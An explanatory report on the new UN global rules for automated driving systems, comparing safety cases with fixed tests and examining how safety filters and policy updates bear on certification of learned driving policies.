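Useful monitoring requires indicators that predict harm. In October 2026, the European Commission presented a test of two indicators, distance to the vehicle ahead and time to collision, on recordings of human drivers that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Judging by the figures in GlobalAutoRegs, distance ranks a randomly chosen crash as riskier than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving 88% of the time, and time to collision does so 83% of the time. The test does not yet show that a driverless fleet with fewer close approaches will have fewer crashes.

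When the system can't continue safely, it must fall back to a "mitigated risk condition", the UN's term for a safe state. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the drafters replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" with this term in at least one annex. The new term seems more accurate, because a car that stops in a traffic lane reduces the risk but may not minimise it.

The rules leave open some questions about this condition. In September 2026 the United Kingdom submitted a paper on how to define it, how to assess its risk and what the manufacturer must do afterwards. An earlier paper from the engineering body SAE, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), argues that manufacturers must report a failure to reach the condition, but not a stop in an unsafe place. On that reading, if a car stopped on a railway crossing and drove off before a train came, the manufacturer would not have to report it as a failure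 to reach the condition. Authorities would then miss an important warning, since Cruise's car in San Francisco injured a pedestrian while carrying out its fallback.

### Different legal effects and dates

The World Forum adopted two instruments because countries belong to two separate agreements.

| | UN Regulation No. 185 | Global Technical Regulation No. 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 1958 | 1998 |
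| Vote | Unanimous, with more than half of the 62 parties taking part | 13 parties in favour, including the United States, Canada and China |
| Effect | Other parties accept an approval that one of them has granted | Each party decides how to put the rules into national law |
| Start | Expected in January 2027 | Depends on each country |

Under the 1958 agreement, an authority examines a vehicle design before sale, and manufacturers can then sell the vehicle in the other countries without further checks. The 1998 agreement has no such mutual recognition. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment; Proposal for a New United Nations Global* (2026) explains that a party should start its national procedure for adopting the rules, but if it concludes that it can't adopt them, it has to give the World Forum its reasons in writing. A party may also set stricter rules. China told the working party that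 its national regulation builds on the UN draft with more detailed provisions.

François Guichard, the working party's secretary, gave AFP the January date. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gives an expected start about a month after the vote. The January date fits better with CLEPA's *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026), in which the European suppliers' association expected the rules to take effect in late 2026 or early 2027.

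Authorities may have to judge the first applications without final guidance. The World Forum is not due to consider the guidance document for adoption until March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation and UN* (2026), which also reports that the drafters plan at least two rounds of amendments, with final proposals due by January 2029. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement from the international motoring federation FIA, treats the rules as a beginning and not as a definitive validation of the technology.

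### The United States and the United Kingdom

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and no federal agency approves a design before sale. Sidley notes that there is no federal regulation on automated driving. Federal law requires safety standards to be specific and objective, so it is difficult to turn a safety case into a standard, and Sidley thinks the country will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its regulations. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance, and the proposed chapters include safety cases, safety management systems and roadworks. It opened a year-long consultation in July 2026. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in February 2026, would expand NHTSA's powers and is intended to replace the states' separate rules with a federal framework. States can still restrict where driverless cars operate, as California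 did when it barred Waymo's from freeways.

The United Kingdom has a dedicated law, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. Besides technical approval of the vehicle, it provides for authorisation of self-driving vehicles, licensing of operators and regulation of vehicles in use. Its safety benchmark is a careful and competent human driver, which is almost the same wording as the UN's. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation a step change for global AV use*, expects the UN rules to shape the technical requirements at the approval stage, which is one part of the wider British regime. UN approval alone would therefore not be enough to let a car drive itself on a British road. In July 2026 the government still had to develop much of the secondary legislation the Act needs.

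### Safety cases or fixed pass marks

Two laboratories that run the same fixed braking test should get nearly the same result, and the public can see which cars passed. The main argument against relying on such tests is that nobody can list everything a vehicle will meet. A roadworks test, for example, could vary the cones, signs, lighting, weather, traffic and road layout. Ten versions of each would give a million combinations, and none would include a worker waving cars through by hand.

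Published tests are especially weak evidence of safety for learned policies, because a company can train on them. A policy may then pass them all and still fail at slightly different roadworks. In its 2022 rules for driverless vehicles, the European Commission accepted that tests alone were not enough and also required a safety management system and safety documentation. In the United States, AAMVA (2026), the association of state and provincial vehicle administrators, supported the UN draft's focus on performance over prescriptive rules.

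Critics of safety cases object that the result depends on the assessor. One may accept 3,000 staged encounters as evidence for a detector, while another asks how many took place at dusk. This matters more under mutual recognition, because a manufacturer could apply to the least demanding authority and sell the car in every other country that applies the Regulation. Shared guidance should reduce these differences, and authorities and industry can compare interpretations at a series of workshops that began in October 2026. But neither gives an assessor the expertise to find a weak argument in a case that may run to thousands of pages.

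Confirmation bias is hard to remove from a safety case because the people who write it want the product to pass, so they tend to look for evidence that supports it. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case, completed the year before, had failed to recognise how serious the fire hazard was. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people involved had widely assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" after decades of flying. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that engineers should try to show that a system is unsafe rather than that it is safe. A good safety case can include that work, for instance by paying a separate team to look for evidence against its claims, but the people writing it have little reason to do so unless somebody requires it.

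Safety cases are hard to compare because two companies can both make sound arguments while defining their operational design domains, reference drivers and acceptable risks differently. A buyer or a city then can't tell from the safety cases which car is safer. Defenders of safety cases can reply that crash rates collected in service allow a fairer comparison than any test, but this works only if every company publishes its mileage.

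Fixed tests and safety cases work best together. An authority could require every car to respond correctly in a few hundred staged situations, some of them secret, and use the safety case to assess everything the tests leave out. It would refuse approval to a car that failed any test, but passing them all would not be enough for approval. The UN rules permit something similar, because authorities can run their own tests to check a manufacturer's claims, but the rules set no common pass mark.

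### UL 4600's answer

The American standards organisation UL first published UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, in 2020. Phil Koopman led the drafting. The standard sets requirements for the safety case and leaves the choice of technology and tests to the developer.

Much of the standard consists of prompts, which are lists of hazards, situations and common mistakes that a safety case has to address. Developers must deal with the mandatory prompts and can set others aside only with a reason. This helps counter confirmation bias, because developers have to answer questions they might have preferred not to ask. The lists can't be complete, but a prompt about "unusual road users" makes the developer think about a whole group, whereas a test would cover one example.

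The standard also requires an independent assessment and safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show whether a claim still holds in service. The delivery robot's case relies on the claim that its detector misses at most one person in 1,000. If the service logs record three misses in 1,000, the claim is false and the company has to act, even if nobody has been hurt. A similar indicator could have counted the closed lanes that Waymo's cars entered.

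UL 4600 does not set an acceptable crash rate or require a driving test. Two vehicles can conform to it and still differ greatly in risk, so the standard improves safety cases without making the vehicles' risks much easier to compare.

### What a safety filter contributes to certification

A safety filter can make a safety case much simpler, because part of the argument no longer depends on the learned policy. *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control* (Hess, Piscol and colleagues, 2026) examines how much a filter simplifies the case under existing safety standards. A safety filter monitors the learned part and switches to a backup when that part leaves its assumed conditions. The team, from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, notes that recent guidance on AI in safety-related systems already recommends both measures.

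They describe risk as a product of four factors:

risk = R_HB × P(E|HB) × P(C|E) × P(S|C)

R_HB is how often the machine behaves hazardously, and P(E|HB) is the probability that this leads to a critical event. P(C|E) is the probability that nobody and nothing can then prevent harm, and P(S|C) is the probability that the harm is severe. The developer has to show that the product of these four terms stays below an acceptable limit.

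Suppose the delivery robot's policy fails to slow down at a blind spot once every ten hours, and somebody is in the way in one such case in ten. Half of these people can't step aside, and one collision in 100 causes a severe injury. The risk is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.00005 per hour

or one severe injury every 20,000 hours.

A filter acts on the third factor, P(C|E). Hess and colleagues show that a filter could in theory reduce this factor to zero, if the conditions of the filter's proof hold exactly and the sensors measure everything accurately. They conclude that in practice a filter can reduce the factor but not eliminate it.

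The detector usually determines how much of the risk remains. If the filter has its own detector, which misses 2% of people, P(C|E) falls from 0.5 to 0.01 and the robot severely injures somebody once every million hours. If the filter shares the policy's detector, the risk can be much higher, because the policy often drives towards people precisely when the detector has missed them. If half of the critical events start with such a miss, P(C|E) falls only to 0.25 and the robot severely injures somebody once every 40,000 hours.

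| Part of the system | What its developer still has to show |
|---|---|
| Safety filter and fallback controller | The safe set is valid, the software matches the proof, and the computer and brakes meet the required performance level |
| Perception and positioning | Misses and measurement errors stay within the limits that the filter assumes |
| Specification | The design domain, the hazards and the limits on disturbances are right for the place of use |
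| Learned policy | Nothing for hazards that the filter fully controls, but everything for the others |

For the first row, certifying a safe set may take as much work as validating the controller it protects, especially for complex machines, according to Hess and colleagues. They expect filters to reduce testing overall, because one proof might cover a whole class of similar situations, but nobody has yet measured the reduction. The second and third rows still apply even with a perfect filter. For example, no filter could have helped the delivery robot's designers notice that pedestrians walk towards it.

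### Changing the policy after approval

Certifying a filter is easier to justify if the developer can then replace the policy without a new approval. ASTM's aviation standard already comes close to allowing this. Hess and colleagues don't discuss updates, but their formula helps show when the same approach would be safe.

The policy's behaviour affects the risk of a collision unless the filter reduces P(C|E) to zero, which no real filter does. Suppose a new policy fails to slow down ten times as often as the old one. The filter with its own detector still stops the robot in 98% of cases, but the risk rises tenfold, to one severe injury every 100,000 hours. The safety case would then no longer be valid, even though the filter's proof still would be.

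An approval could set a limit on how often the filter may intervene. The developer would run each new version of the policy through the same trials and release it without a new assessment if it stayed within the limit. The developer would also have to check that the detector's error rate still holds under the new policy. The count of interventions can't include people whom the filter failed to detect, so the developer needs a separate check, such as staged encounters.

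Some claims in a safety case need fresh evidence whenever the policy changes, even if a filter prevents collisions, because the new policy could still block a wheelchair ramp or stop in the middle of a road. For cars, the safety case under the UN rules covers the whole driving task, including compliance with traffic laws, so a collision filter could spare the manufacturer only part of the work of producing new evidence.

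A separate regulation, UN Regulation No. 156, covers software updates. It requires manufacturers to assess whether an update affects an approved system and to return to the authority if the approval needs changing. The UN working party adopted amendments to the regulation in September 2026. A new driving policy will usually affect the evidence in the safety case, so a manufacturer can't assume that an unchanged filter makes the update exempt.

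In an end-to-end system, one network handles everything from camera images to driving decisions. Retraining it changes both perception and driving, so the filter no longer has an approved detector to use. In October 2026 Japan proposed that the UN drafters examine whether these systems need their own requirements, on the grounds that their behaviour is hard to reproduce and the causes of accidents are hard to find. Until such requirements exist, a developer who wants to make frequent updates to an end-to-end policy should give the filter its own sensors and detector, and change those as rarely as possible.
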